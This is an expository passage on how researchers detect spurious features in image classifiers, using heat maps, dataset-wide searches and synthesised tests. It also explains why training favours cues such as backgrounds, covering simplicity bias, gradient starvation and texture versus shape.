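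*UNBOX* (2026) uses words instead of pictures to describe what raises a class score. In its examples, general scenes of typing raised the "space bar" score whether or not the key was visible, and background vegetation contributed to the "daisy" score. These are individual examples, but the "space bar" result agrees with the earlier experiments on Hard ImageNet, which includes the same class.

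## Heat maps and searches for spurious features across a dataset

A heat map marks how much each region of a real photograph contributed to one class score. Unlike a synthesised image, the photograph is one that the network might be given in use, such as a picture of a fork on a table. Researchers have also compared heat maps across thousands of photographs to find cues that nobody had listed in advance.

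### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, compute a heat map from the last convolutional layer of a network. In that layer, the responses of each detector still form a grid that roughly follows the layout of the photograph. Let A^k_ij be the response of detector k in row i and column j, and s_c the score of class c. The method gives each detector a weight,

α_k = (1/Z) · Σ over i and j of ∂s_c/∂A^k_ij,

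where Z is the number of positions in the grid. The weight is the average rate at which the class score would rise if the detector responded a little more strongly. The method then adds up the weighted grids and replaces negative totals with zero:

map_ij = max(0, Σ over k of α_k · A^k_ij).

In an invented example for the class "fork", the grid has four positions and the layer has three detectors, with weights of 0.5 for tines, 0.2 for a table and −0.4 for the bowl of a spoon.

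| Position | Tines | Table | Spoon bowl | Weighted sum | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 0 | 2 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Top right | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The map is brightest on the tines and dimmer on the table. The spoon, which is evidence against "fork", does not appear. Selvaraju and colleagues reveal such evidence by reversing the sign of the gradient to compute another map, which marks regions whose removal would make the network more confident.

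The maps are coarse. In two of the networks they used, the grid was 14 by 14, so each cell covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels in a 224 by 224 pixel picture.

A large, dim region of a heat map can contribute more to the class score than a small, bright one. In a network such as ResNet-50, which averages its final features over the picture, the weighted sum at each position is proportional to what that position adds to the score. Suppose a fork's tines fill three cells and contribute 2 in each, while a table fills 100 cells and contributes 0.1 in each. The tines look twenty times as bright, but they contribute 6 in total and the table contributes 10.

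### LIME

Grad-CAM requires access to the inside of the network. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed LIME, which needs only the network's outputs. LIME divides the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels, and makes many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out. It then runs the classifier on every copy and fits a simple formula to the results.

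Let z be a list with a 1 for each visible patch and a 0 for each grey one, and let f(z) be the probability that the classifier gives the class for that copy. LIME looks for the weights w that minimise

Σ over copies of π(z) · (f(z) − w · z)²,

with no more than K weights different from zero. The factor π(z) gives more influence to copies that resemble the original photograph. The patches with the largest positive weights form the explanation.

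For example, suppose a photograph has only two patches, an animal and some snow. The classifier gives "wolf" a probability of 0.9 for the whole picture, 0.7 when only the snow is visible, 0.2 when only the animal is visible and 0 when both are greyed out. Weights of 0.7 for the snow and 0.2 for the animal fit all four results exactly.

The formula can only add contributions, so it misrepresents a classifier that needs both patches at once. If the probability is 0.9 for the whole picture and 0 for the other three copies, and all copies count equally, the best weights are 0.3 for each patch. The formula predicts 0.3 for snow alone, but the classifier's probability is 0. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest reporting how well the formula fits.

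LIME has one advantage over Grad-CAM because it changes the picture and records how the network's output changes. But photographs full of grey patches are unlike the images most networks were trained on, so the grey itself may cause some of the effect. LIME was also slow in 2016, taking about ten minutes to explain one prediction of an Inception network.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier to test whether explanations help people notice one. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and trained a simple classifier on features from an early layer of an Inception network. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

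The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one machine learning course. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers. Eight answers were correct, and the two errors were on a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The researchers asked whether the students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. The researchers then showed the same photographs with LIME's explanations and repeated the questions.

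| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations very probably helped, since nearly all the students mentioned snow after seeing them. But the husky experiment had no comparison group that just looked at the photographs a second time. The cue was also easy to guess, and 12 students had suspected it from the two errors alone. The experiment also didn't include a reliable classifier, so it cannot show whether explanations would make people distrust one.

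Selvaraju and colleagues describe an unplanned fault in a network they trained to distinguish doctors from nurses, using the top 250 image-search results for each. It did well on other pictures from the same search engine but reached only 82% accuracy on a different test. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network misclassified several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. A rule based only on gender would therefore have been right on about 85% of such pictures.

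The researchers added pictures of female doctors and male nurses to the training data while keeping the number of pictures per class the same, and the retrained network scored 90% on a more balanced test. The heat maps alone could not have identified gender as the cue, because a network relying on surgical caps or glasses would have produced maps that highlighted much the same area. The conclusion also relied on the pattern of errors and the counts in the training data.

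### A tag on photographs of horses

Looking at heat maps one by one is slow, and a cue that appears in a fifth of the pictures is easy to miss in a small sample. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), by Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, describes spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups the maps automatically.

The procedure computes a map for every photograph of a class, shrinks the maps to a common size and measures how similar each pair is. Let w_ij be the similarity of maps i and j, W the table of all these values, and D a table with the row totals d_i = Σ_j w_ij on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The analysis uses

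L = D − W.

The number of eigenvalues of L close to zero indicates how many separate groups of maps there are. L multiplies certain vectors by a single number, and these numbers are its eigenvalues. Suppose four maps form two pairs, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0 between pairs. The eigenvalues are then 0, 0, 2 and 2. The jump from 0 to 2 after the second eigenvalue indicates two groups, and a person can then look at a few maps from each.

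The analysis showed that a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that is not a deep neural network, relied on a photographer's tag to identify some horse photographs. About a fifth of the horse photographs had the tag in a lower corner, and one group of heat maps highlighted that area. Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the tag's role by editing images. When they removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a car, it classified the image as a horse.

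The tag was an especially favourable case because it always appeared in about the same place, so its maps closely resembled one another. A feeding bucket that might stand anywhere in a picture would produce more scattered maps. In *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026) tried SpRAy on a network that detects eyeglasses. The eigenvalues suggested nine groups, but a plot of the maps looked mostly continuous. Many maps highlighted the area around the glasses, so it was unclear whether the network was using the glasses or something near them. Chen and colleagues were comparing SpRAy with a method they had invented, and they had to write their own version of SpRAy, so the comparison isn't quite neutral.

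### Salient ImageNet

To search ImageNet, Singla and Feizi began with neurons instead of photographs. They used a ResNet-50 trained against small adversarial pixel changes, because the neurons in such networks tend to respond to properties that people can recognise. For each class, they ranked the neurons of the layer just before the class scores by

importance = average response of the neuron × its weight in the class score,

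averaging over the training photographs that the network assigned to the class. They kept the top five neurons for each of 232 classes, which they had chosen mainly because various networks found them either very easy or very hard.

Five online workers reviewed each of the 1,160 combinations of class and neuron. They saw the five photographs that activated the neuron most, heat maps for those photographs, and versions of the photographs altered to activate it even more. A majority vote decided whether the feature was core or spurious. The 160 spurious features came from 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", workers judged all five features spurious.

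The researchers then applied each judgement to the 65 training photographs of the class with the highest activation for the neuron, and used the heat maps to mark where the feature was. In a check of the 160 spurious features, workers agreed in 95% of cases that the strongest and weakest of these 65 photographs showed the same feature. This produced 52,521 photographs with marked features from about 5,800 individual judgements, plus the 800 in the check.

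The marked areas made it possible to test other networks by adding noise to one feature at a time. An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified 95.4% of a set of drake (male duck) pictures. Noise on spurious features, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on core features, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core feature.

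Averaged over classes, however, noise on core features and noise on spurious features hurt performance about equally in all four networks tested. Singla and Feizi take this as a sign that networks don't distinguish between the two kinds of feature. The drake result is easier to interpret, because noise on the bird barely affected the same network's performance on the same class.

### Photographs with the cue but without the object

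Adding noise to a region can show that a network is sensitive to it, but not that the cue there is enough to produce the answer. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023) call a spurious feature harmful if it makes a classifier predict a class when the object is absent. They searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for such features.

Their method looks for what varies within a class. For class k, let φ(x) be the list of responses in the layer just before the class scores, and w_k the weights that turn these responses into the score. Multiplying the lists entry by entry gives the contribution of each neuron,

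ψ_k(x) = w_k ⊙ φ(x),

and these contributions add up to the class score, apart from a constant. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, then finds the directions in which the contributions differ most between training photographs of the class.

Suppose a "hummingbird" score depends on two neurons. A beak detector contributes 4 in every photograph, and a bird-feeder detector contributes 3 in half of them and 0 in the rest. The average contributions are 4 and 1.5, so a ranking by average puts the beak first. But only the feeder's contribution varies, so the main component is the feeder. This component raises the score by 1.5 from its average of 5.5 when a feeder is present and lowers it by 1.5 when one is absent. The method is therefore good at finding a cue that appears in only part of a class.

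About 15% of ImageNet's training photographs of hummingbirds show a feeder, and another 15% show part of one. Neuhaus and colleagues found this spurious feature with their component analysis, but none of the five most important neurons from the Salient ImageNet method corresponded to it. They also found graffiti for "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves for "koala", which the earlier method had missed too.

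The network again had 2,048 neurons in that layer, which gave too many components for people to inspect. For each class, a program took the 128 components that varied most, synthesised an image that strongly excited each one, and kept the ten whose images gave the class the highest probability. One researcher looked at these images together with training photographs and Grad-CAM maps, which took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. A second person checked the 337 components the first had marked, and 322 remained, from 230 classes.

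| | Classes examined | Spurious features found | Human effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Singla and Feizi** | 232 | 160 in 93 classes | 1,160 tasks, each done by five workers |
| **Neuhaus and colleagues** | 1,000 | 322 in 230 classes | About 13 hours, plus a second person's check |

According to Neuhaus and colleagues, a later, larger version of Salient ImageNet identified 630 spurious features in 357 classes, a higher number partly because its criteria were looser. The totals therefore depend on the criteria used, and neither is an estimate of how many spurious features ImageNet contains.

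To verify the features, the researchers sorted nine million photographs from another collection, OpenImages, by how strongly they activated each component. They then looked for pictures that contained the cue but not the object. Four networks all labelled some pictures of bird feeders "hummingbird", including two with bees on the feeder, even though "bee" is also an ImageNet class. They also labelled walls with graffiti "freight car". These pictures are like the "arm only" case in the dumbbell test, but they are real photographs with nothing pasted in.

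The dataset Spurious ImageNet contains, for each of 100 features, 75 photographs that show the feature without the class object. It is used to test how well a classifier separates these photographs from real test pictures of the class. For hummingbirds, for instance, the score is the probability that a random test picture of a hummingbird gets a higher "hummingbird" probability than a random photograph from the hummingbird set. A perfect classifier would score 1, and guessing would give 0.5. The network used for the search averaged 0.63. In the main comparison, the highest average was 0.94, from a network trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet in which some of the cues, such as bird feeders, are classes themselves. Among networks whose training ended on the usual 1,000 classes, the best averaged about 0.92.

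The researchers included a photograph only if at least two of four chosen networks had already misclassified it, so the dataset consists of known failures and these scores should not be read as error rates. The failures carry over to networks that were not used in the search, which suggests that their main cause is the training photographs rather than a quirk of one model.

### Automated searches in 2026

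Both searches of ImageNet still required access to a network's inner layers and people to look at pictures. *UNBOX* needs only the probabilities a classifier returns, so it could in principle audit a commercial service whose owner reveals nothing else.

The program begins with a short description, such as "a picture of a random object". An image generator turns the description into a picture, and the classifier returns the probability of the chosen class. One language model suggests how to change the description, depending on whether the probability is rising or falling, and another rewrites it. The program also tests individual words from successful descriptions by generating a picture from each word alone. At the end it lists the words that produced the highest probabilities.

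On Waterbirds, the words included "branch" for land birds and "water" for water birds, although in this case an image-captioning model extracted them from the generated pictures. The researchers already knew which cue to expect, so this result checks the method and is not a discovery. For ImageNet, they examined 30 classes and measured how close the descriptions were in meaning to the class names. They acknowledge that this is a poor test of finding spurious cues, because a description that correctly identified "typing" as the cue for "space bar" would score lower.

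The method is slow and works best for things that have names. One step takes about 15 seconds on two powerful processors, so a class that used all 1,000 permitted steps would take more than four hours. The method did badly on "howler monkey", which the researchers attribute to the subtle textures of the foliage in the photographs, which are hard to put into words.

Chen and colleagues' method, DETECT, makes small, controlled changes to artificial photographs. It uses StyleGAN, an image generator with thousands of internal settings, many of which control a single visible property, such as eyebrow height or the direction of the light. DETECT finds the settings that most affect the classifier's score, changes them one at a time and records which changes reduce the score by at least 40%. A model that handles images and text then compares the pictures before and after each change and classifies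 the change as relevant or irrelevant to the task.

Two networks that detect eyeglasses, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer called SWAG, were right on 99.7% and 99.2% of test pictures, respectively. Of the settings that strongly affected the ResNet-50, 65% concerned the glasses, compared with 41% for SWAG. The irrelevant settings included eyebrow height and clothing for the ResNet-50, and lighting and face width for SWAG.

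The percentages depend on which changes are defined as irrelevant. The list for the ResNet-50 includes the style of the glasses' frame, which is part of the glasses, although changing it doesn't change the correct label. The settings are also not perfectly separate, so an eyebrow edit may slightly alter the glasses. The method also needs a good generator for the kind of picture being studied, which is easier to obtain for faces than for all 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

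### When the map lights up the background

For several reasons, a heat map can highlight the background even when the classifier doesn't rely on it, although people often infer that it does.

A region can contribute to the score without changing the network's answer. In the invented dumbbell test, network A used the arm as evidence but still recognised a dumbbell without an arm. A heat map would highlight the arm for network A as well as for the two networks that failed without it. A Grad-CAM map also shows how the score responds to very small changes in the detectors, whereas removing an arm is a large change.

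Selvaraju and colleagues compared their heat maps with the effect of covering patches of the picture. Over 2,510 images, the average rank correlation was 0.254, where 1 would mean identical rankings of the patches. Of the other methods they compared, only a sharper variant of their own scored higher (0.261). The correlation is still low, although covering a patch has side effects and is not a perfect standard.

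A heat map that highlights the object can be just as misleading. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a picture of a boxer and a cat so that the network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer" one of about 10⁻²⁰. The Grad-CAM maps for the two animals still highlighted the right places. The researchers present this as a strength of the method, and for locating objects it is. But it also means that a network can produce a sensible-looking map for "boxer" while giving that class almost no probability.

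Even when the object determines the network's answer, a heat map doesn't identify which of the object's properties the network used. In Arjovsky and colleagues' coloured digits, a network that uses colour and one that uses shape would both produce maps that highlight the digit. Likewise, a map of a cat with an elephant's skin texture would highlight the cat whether the network used shape or texture. Other properties, such as size and the overall tint of a photograph, have no specific location in the image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia pictures "retro", which no selection of patches can explain. Singla and Feizi warn that their method may also miss such cues.

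A region may also contain several things. One of Singla and Feizi's maps covered both a cougar and some wires. When they altered the picture to excite the neuron further, wires appeared, which suggested that the neuron responded to wires and not to the cougar.

Heat maps are especially poor at revealing that a network has missed an object. The network that rejects a lone dumbbell does so because there is no arm in the image, and a heat map cannot highlight an arm that isn't there. The map for "dumbbell" would probably highlight the dumbbell and look reasonable.

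### Sanity checks and unsuspected cues

Some heat maps look convincing even though they depend very little on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's parameters with random values and checked whether the maps changed. Grad-CAM's maps changed, but those of Guided Grad-CAM, the sharper variant, stayed much the same, so they cannot explain what the network learned. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) replied in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some of these results may reflect the tasks in the experiments more than the methods. Passing the check is a minimum requirement, since a map can depend on the parameters and still misrepresent them.

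It is harder to test whether heat maps reveal a cue that nobody suspects. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added artificial cues to training images, so they knew which networks relied on them, then judged the explanations as someone who didn't know the cue would. The methods were ineffective, particularly for cues that people don't readily see, such as a blurred background. Some heat maps also pointed to a spurious cue in networks that did not use it.

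This seems at odds with the cases of the snow, the hairstyles and the photographer's tag, but those cues were all visible and easy to name once the map highlighted them. Selvaraju and colleagues also had a list of errors, and Lapuschkin and colleagues had a whole dataset of maps to compare. Neuhaus and colleagues describe such methods as having had "mixed success", but say that maps are easier to interpret for networks trained against adversarial changes. They searched with such networks and then tested ordinary ones, as did Singla and Feizi. This kind of search could miss a cue that only ordinary networks use.

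### Which conclusions need a changed image

A heat map can suggest where to look, but testing stronger claims about a cue requires photographs in which something has changed. The table lists the evidence needed for each claim about arms and dumbbells.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| This part of the photograph raised the "dumbbell" score | A heat map, checked by covering or blurring the region |
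| The arm raised it, not the sleeve or the skin colour | Copies of the photograph that differ only in the arm, the sleeve or the colour |
| An arm is enough for the answer "dumbbell" | Photographs of arms without dumbbells |
| The network needs the arm | Photographs of dumbbells without arms |
| The network often fails for this reason | A count of such failures on pictures from the intended use |

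Neuhaus and colleagues used existing photographs of feeders without hummingbirds instead of editing images, which avoided the rough edges and wrong lighting of composites. But such photographs differ from pictures of hummingbirds in many other ways, so a garden or a red flower might have caused some of the errors. Many of the pictures their program retrieved for "hummingbird" showed red flowers and no feeder, and the researchers had to search Flickr separately for feeders.

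## Why training favours some cues over others

A classifier can learn to rely on an arm or a bird feeder because the training photographs fit several rules equally well. It can also do so when the photographs favour the right rule but training produces a different one. New photographs can resolve the ambiguity in the first case, but they may not help much in the second, because the old photographs already contained evidence that training did not use.

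### What the photographs leave open

Suppose that in a collection of photographs, every dumbbell is in someone's hand, and the other photographs show hammers, flutes and chairs, some with people and some without.

| | Arm in the picture | No arm in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| **Dumbbell** | Many photographs | None |
| **No dumbbell** | Many photographs | Many photographs |

The photographs of people holding hammers show that an arm alone doesn't mean a dumbbell. But the rules "a dumbbell shape" and "a dumbbell shape with an arm" both fit every photograph, because none shows a dumbbell without an arm. Which of these two rules the network learns therefore depends on the training method. Mordvintsev and colleagues guessed in 2015 that their network had learned from a collection like this one.

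Such gaps presumably come from how people take photographs. They photograph a dumbbell when someone is lifting it, and a hummingbird where it comes close enough, often at a feeder. ImageNet's pictures came from websites, so they reflect these habits.

Collecting more pictures from the same source does not change the correlation. If 90% of the dumbbell photographs on a website show an arm, a sample of 100 will contain about 10 without one, and a sample of 10,000 will contain about 1,000. The share showing an arm varies by about 3 percentage points in samples of 100 and 0.3 in samples of 10,000, so the larger sample only matches the proportion on the website more closely. If every dumbbell photograph on the website shows an arm, a sample of any size will contain no exceptions.

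Giving each image a single label creates another ambiguity. ImageNet has a class for the space bar and others for keyboards, and every ordinary keyboard has a space bar. When a photograph of a whole keyboard is labelled "computer keyboard", the loss penalises the network for a high "space bar" score, even though the space bar is visible. The network therefore has to do more than detect the key. It has to learn which kinds of pictures people label "space bar", and the framing or surroundings may be the best cue.

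### One step of gradient descent

Training can start with the wrong cue even when the data contain enough information to reject it. Take two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and a classifier with two features. The core feature x_c always equals the label. The spurious feature x_s has size 3 and agrees with the label's sign in 90% of the examples. The larger size could represent a background that fills much more of the picture than the object does. The classifier answers with the sign of w_c · x_c + w_s · x_s, and the loss for one example is the logistic loss (the cross-entropy loss for two classes):

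ln(1 + exp(−y · (w_c · x_c + w_s · x_s))).

Both weights start at zero, so the classifier gives every example a probability of 0.5. The sizes of the two gradients, averaged over the examples, are

core: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5,

spurious: 0.5 × (0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 3) = 1.2.

The less reliable cue has the larger gradient. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step sets the core feature's weight to 0.05 and the less reliable cue's weight to 0.12. The correct class then leads by 0.05 + 3 × 0.12 = 0.41 when the cues agree but trails by 0.31 when they disagree, so the classifier gets every example with conflicting cues wrong. Its accuracy is 90%, although the core feature alone would give 100%.

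The preference doesn't last in this example. The classifier soon becomes confident about the common examples, so their gradients shrink. The exceptions' gradients then dominate and push the spurious weight back down. After about 95 steps, the core weight is more than three times the spurious one, and the classifier labels every example correctly. If training continues, the spurious weight settles at about 0.37, while the core weight keeps growing, but more slowly over time. The classifier still relies partly on the background, so a misleading background of size 12 would override the object until the core weight passed 4.4.

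A single gradient step explains why a classifier might learn the background first, but not why it would still depend on the background at the end of training.

### When the core feature is always right

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied this puzzle with almost the same two features in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. A classifier trained indefinitely on the logistic loss approaches the max-margin classifier, which puts its boundary as far as possible from the nearest example. With only four kinds of point (two objects, each on two backgrounds), the max-margin classifier does not use the background. Earlier explanations mostly relied on the core feature being noisy or hard to extract, but here it is neither.

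Yet the problem returns with slightly more realistic data. Nagarajan and colleagues split handwritten digits into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, and turned each digit into a list of numbers long enough for a linear classifier to separate the classes perfectly. They added one more number, representing a background colour, that matched the label with some probability in training and never matched it in the test. As they raised that probability from 50% to 100%, the max-margin classifier's test accuracy fell steadily, even though it didn't need the colour to get every training example right.

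They trace such failures to two kinds of imbalance that a spurious correlation creates in the data, which they call statistical and geometric. The slow decline of the spurious weight in the calculation above illustrates how a statistical imbalance can matter, since training always stops after a finite time.

A variation on the same calculation illustrates the geometric kind. Suppose the object is partly hidden in some photographs, so the core feature has the right sign but a size of only 0.2. The common combinations of object and background include many photographs, so some of these hard cases will be among them, but the rare combinations may include none. If the classifier uses only the core feature, the distance from its decision boundary to the nearest example is 0.2. If it also uses the background, with about 0.13 times the weight of the core feature, the distance rises to 0.59. The max-margin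 classifier therefore uses the background, although the core feature is never wrong. It would then misclassify a partly hidden object on an unusual background, because 0.2 − 0.13 × 3 is below zero.

### Simplicity bias

Neural networks can learn curved and broken boundaries as well as straight ones, so the shape of the boundary a cue needs is another reason training favours some cues over others. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) define a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to classify as accurately as possible using that feature. A feature that is positive for one class and negative for the other needs one piece, while a feature along which the classes alternate in five bands needs four.

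Researchers built datasets in which one simple feature and many complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. To find out which features a trained network used, they replaced a feature's value in each test example with the value from a randomly chosen example. The network's accuracy fell to chance when they scrambled the simple feature this way, but did not change when they scrambled all the complex ones, even when there were 249 of them.

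They repeated the test with images, placing a handwritten digit above a small photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard convolutional networks, including ResNet-50, reached 100% accuracy by using only the digit. One of them, GoogLeNet, was right 95.4% of the time when it had to learn from the vehicles alone, so the networks could have learned to use the photographs.

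In these experiments the simple cue was perfect, so ignoring the others did not reduce accuracy on ordinary test data. Shah and colleagues therefore made the simple feature noisy, so that it was right only 95% of the time, and left the complex features perfect. Fully connected networks, which have no convolution, still relied only on the noisy feature and scored about 94% to 95% on test data. Their training accuracy was above 98%, so they had presumably memorised many of the examples where that feature was wrong. When trained without the noisy feature, the same networks learned the complex ones and scored 100% on test data, so adding a weak but easy cue made them less accurate even without distribution shift.

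Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, reached a similar result with a different definition of difficulty. Their inputs were lists of 32 ones and zeros. Half of each list held an easy feature, which a single layer could extract, and the other half held a hard one, which needed several layers. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, but a five-layer network relied more on the easy feature even when that feature matched only 80%.

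They also made pictures of shapes that varied in texture and colour, and trained networks on sets where two of these properties predicted the label equally well. To see what a network had learned, they trained a linear classifier to recover each property from the outputs of the network's late layers. Colour was easier to recover than shape, and shape was easier than texture. The order was the same in untrained networks with random weights. The network's design and the images apparently make some cues easier to read from the start, and training then strengthens those cues. The neglected property was sometimes harder to recover after training than before, even though it had predicted the label perfectly.

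All of this evidence comes from artificial data. Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the same happens with real photographs, where it is unclear how to count the pieces of a boundary between "fork" and "spoon". In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) also note that earlier work used semi-synthetic datasets because features are easier to define there. They rigorously define and establish simplicity bias, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

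Simplicity bias can do harm even without a spurious correlation. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that the bias can disadvantage one group of examples in a balanced dataset with no obvious shortcut, if that group is more complex for the model. Equalising the numbers of water birds on land and on water might therefore leave some difference in accuracy between the two groups.

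### Gradient starvation

An easy cue can also slow the learning of a harder one by reducing the errors that drive training. An example's influence on the next training step is proportional to one minus the probability the network gives the correct label. With two classes, this quantity starts at 0.5. Once an easy cue has raised the correct class's logit 4 above the other's, it falls to about 0.018, which is 28 times smaller. Little gradient then remains to strengthen a harder feature in the same image.

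*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a case in which frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, give a more general account. Let s_i be the strength of feature i in the training data and z_j the network's response to feature j at the end of training. Feature i starves feature j if

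dz_j / d(s_i²) < 0,

so that making one feature stronger weakens the final response to the other. They prove that this happens with the cross-entropy loss when two features differ in strength and training couples them, under assumptions that make the network behave like a linear function of its parameters.

A simple demonstration uses points on a plane in two interlocking curves. When the curves overlapped slightly from left to right, a network learned a curved boundary that used both horizontal and vertical position. When the researchers moved the curves a little further apart, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network learned to use almost only horizontal position. Training for longer, changing the architecture and applying several standard techniques against overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

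They also tested the account on Arjovsky and colleagues' coloured digits, by adding a penalty on large class scores that should stop one feature from crowding out another. When the colours were reversed, an ordinary network was right on 23.9% of the digits and the penalised network on 67.2%. The penalised network still used colour, since both networks were right 9.4% of the time when given only the reversed colour, with no digit. But the penalised one was much less confident, so the digit's shape could outweigh the colour when both were present.

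This is good evidence that the ordinary network's confidence in colour was part of the problem. The coloured digits are not a pure case of starvation, though, because colour predicted the training labels better than shape did, so even a classifier that weighted the two cues perfectly would have relied heavily on colour. The researchers also chose the settings for every method using the test data, which inflates the results.

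Gradient starvation can help when the easy feature still predicts the label in new pictures, because ignoring weaker features can keep a network from learning accidental details of the training set.

### Predictive cues and available cues

These experiments all suggest that a network's choice depends on how easy a cue is to extract as well as how well it predicts the label. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call these properties availability and predictivity, and vary them separately. They generated data with a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut that was right at most as often. They made the shortcut more available by multiplying its values. For each trained network, they measured

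bias = reliance of the network on the shortcut − reliance of the best possible classifier.

The subtraction matters because some reliance on a correlated cue is statistically correct, as in the dumbbell calculation. A positive bias means the network uses the shortcut more than the data justify.

Networks often preferred the more available of two equally predictive features, and sometimes preferred it even when it was less predictive. The bias grew with the number of layers. Linear models showed comparatively little of it, but a single layer of non-linear neurons was enough to produce it. The result for linear models agrees with the gradient-step example, in which a linear classifier corrected its early mistake.

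Their theory, for very wide networks with one such layer, gives a simple rule for which feature has more influence. Let a be a feature's amplification and μ its average distance from zero in units of its own spread, so that a larger μ means a more predictive feature. The network is more sensitive to the shortcut if

a_s · μ_s > a_c · μ_c.

A core feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of about 1.28. If the shortcut's amplification is four times as large, the shortcut has more influence once its μ exceeds 0.32, which corresponds to being right about 63% of the time. The derivation uses several approximations, and the difference in sensitivity appears only in a ninth derivative, so the rule is better at predicting which feature is preferred than how strongly.

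In one experiment, a ResNet-18 was trained on images containing a circle and a square, whose colours predicted the label. The network relied more on the larger object's colour, even when that colour was the less reliable cue. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than objects do, which may be one reason networks learn them so readily.

They then varied how often the background indicated the label in Waterbirds, while the bird indicated it 99% of the time. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds in the wrong habitat fell much faster than it would for a statistically optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or removing its colour all raised accuracy on those pictures. These results are the strongest sign that availability matters outside artificial data, although the Waterbirds images are themselves composites.

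A cue's availability may be hard to separate from its correlation with the label. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured availability in trained models and found that it rose as the shortcut's correlation with the label increased. The measure was also less reliable on Waterbirds, where the large number of land birds became another shortcut. When several shortcuts compete, the measure can miss one that the network learns later.

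### Texture and shape

The best-known claim about cue preference is that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet favour texture over shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos and colleagues used a program that repaints one picture with the surface pattern of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The networks mostly named the object that supplied the texture, while people mostly named the one that supplied the shape.

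*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that the test favoured this result. The repainting carried over colours and small pieces of outline as well as texture. It also covered the background, so more of the picture pointed to the texture's class. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape. A classifier can also favour a cue when cues conflict without needing it to classify an ordinary picture.

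The researchers removed one kind of cue at a time from 800 ImageNet photographs in 16 broad categories. A smoothing filter that preserves edges reduced texture. Cutting each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupted the object's overall shape, and a 6 by 6 grid also disrupted the shapes of its parts. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second.

A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its original accuracy on images with reduced texture and 83% on images with disrupted overall shape. When the shapes of parts were disrupted, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape, such as the outline of a wheel or an ear.

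The comparison between texture and local shape is less even than it looks from these percentages. By the researchers' own measures, the filter left about 52% of the texture in a picture, but the finer shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. A stronger filter might have lowered accuracy further. The researchers had also chosen most of the photographs because a ResNet-50 classified them very confidently, and such pictures may contain enough other evidence for a network to classify them without one cue. The experiment weakens the claim that these networks need texture more than any other cue, but it is less convincing as a ranking of cues.

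Changing the training made a large difference even with the same architecture. A ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe, including heavier augmentation, kept 62% of its accuracy when the researchers disrupted local shape. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith had already argued in 2020 that augmentation influences the preference between texture and shape more than architecture does. For example, blurring some of the training images makes fine texture a less reliable cue, so the network tends to rely more on shape.

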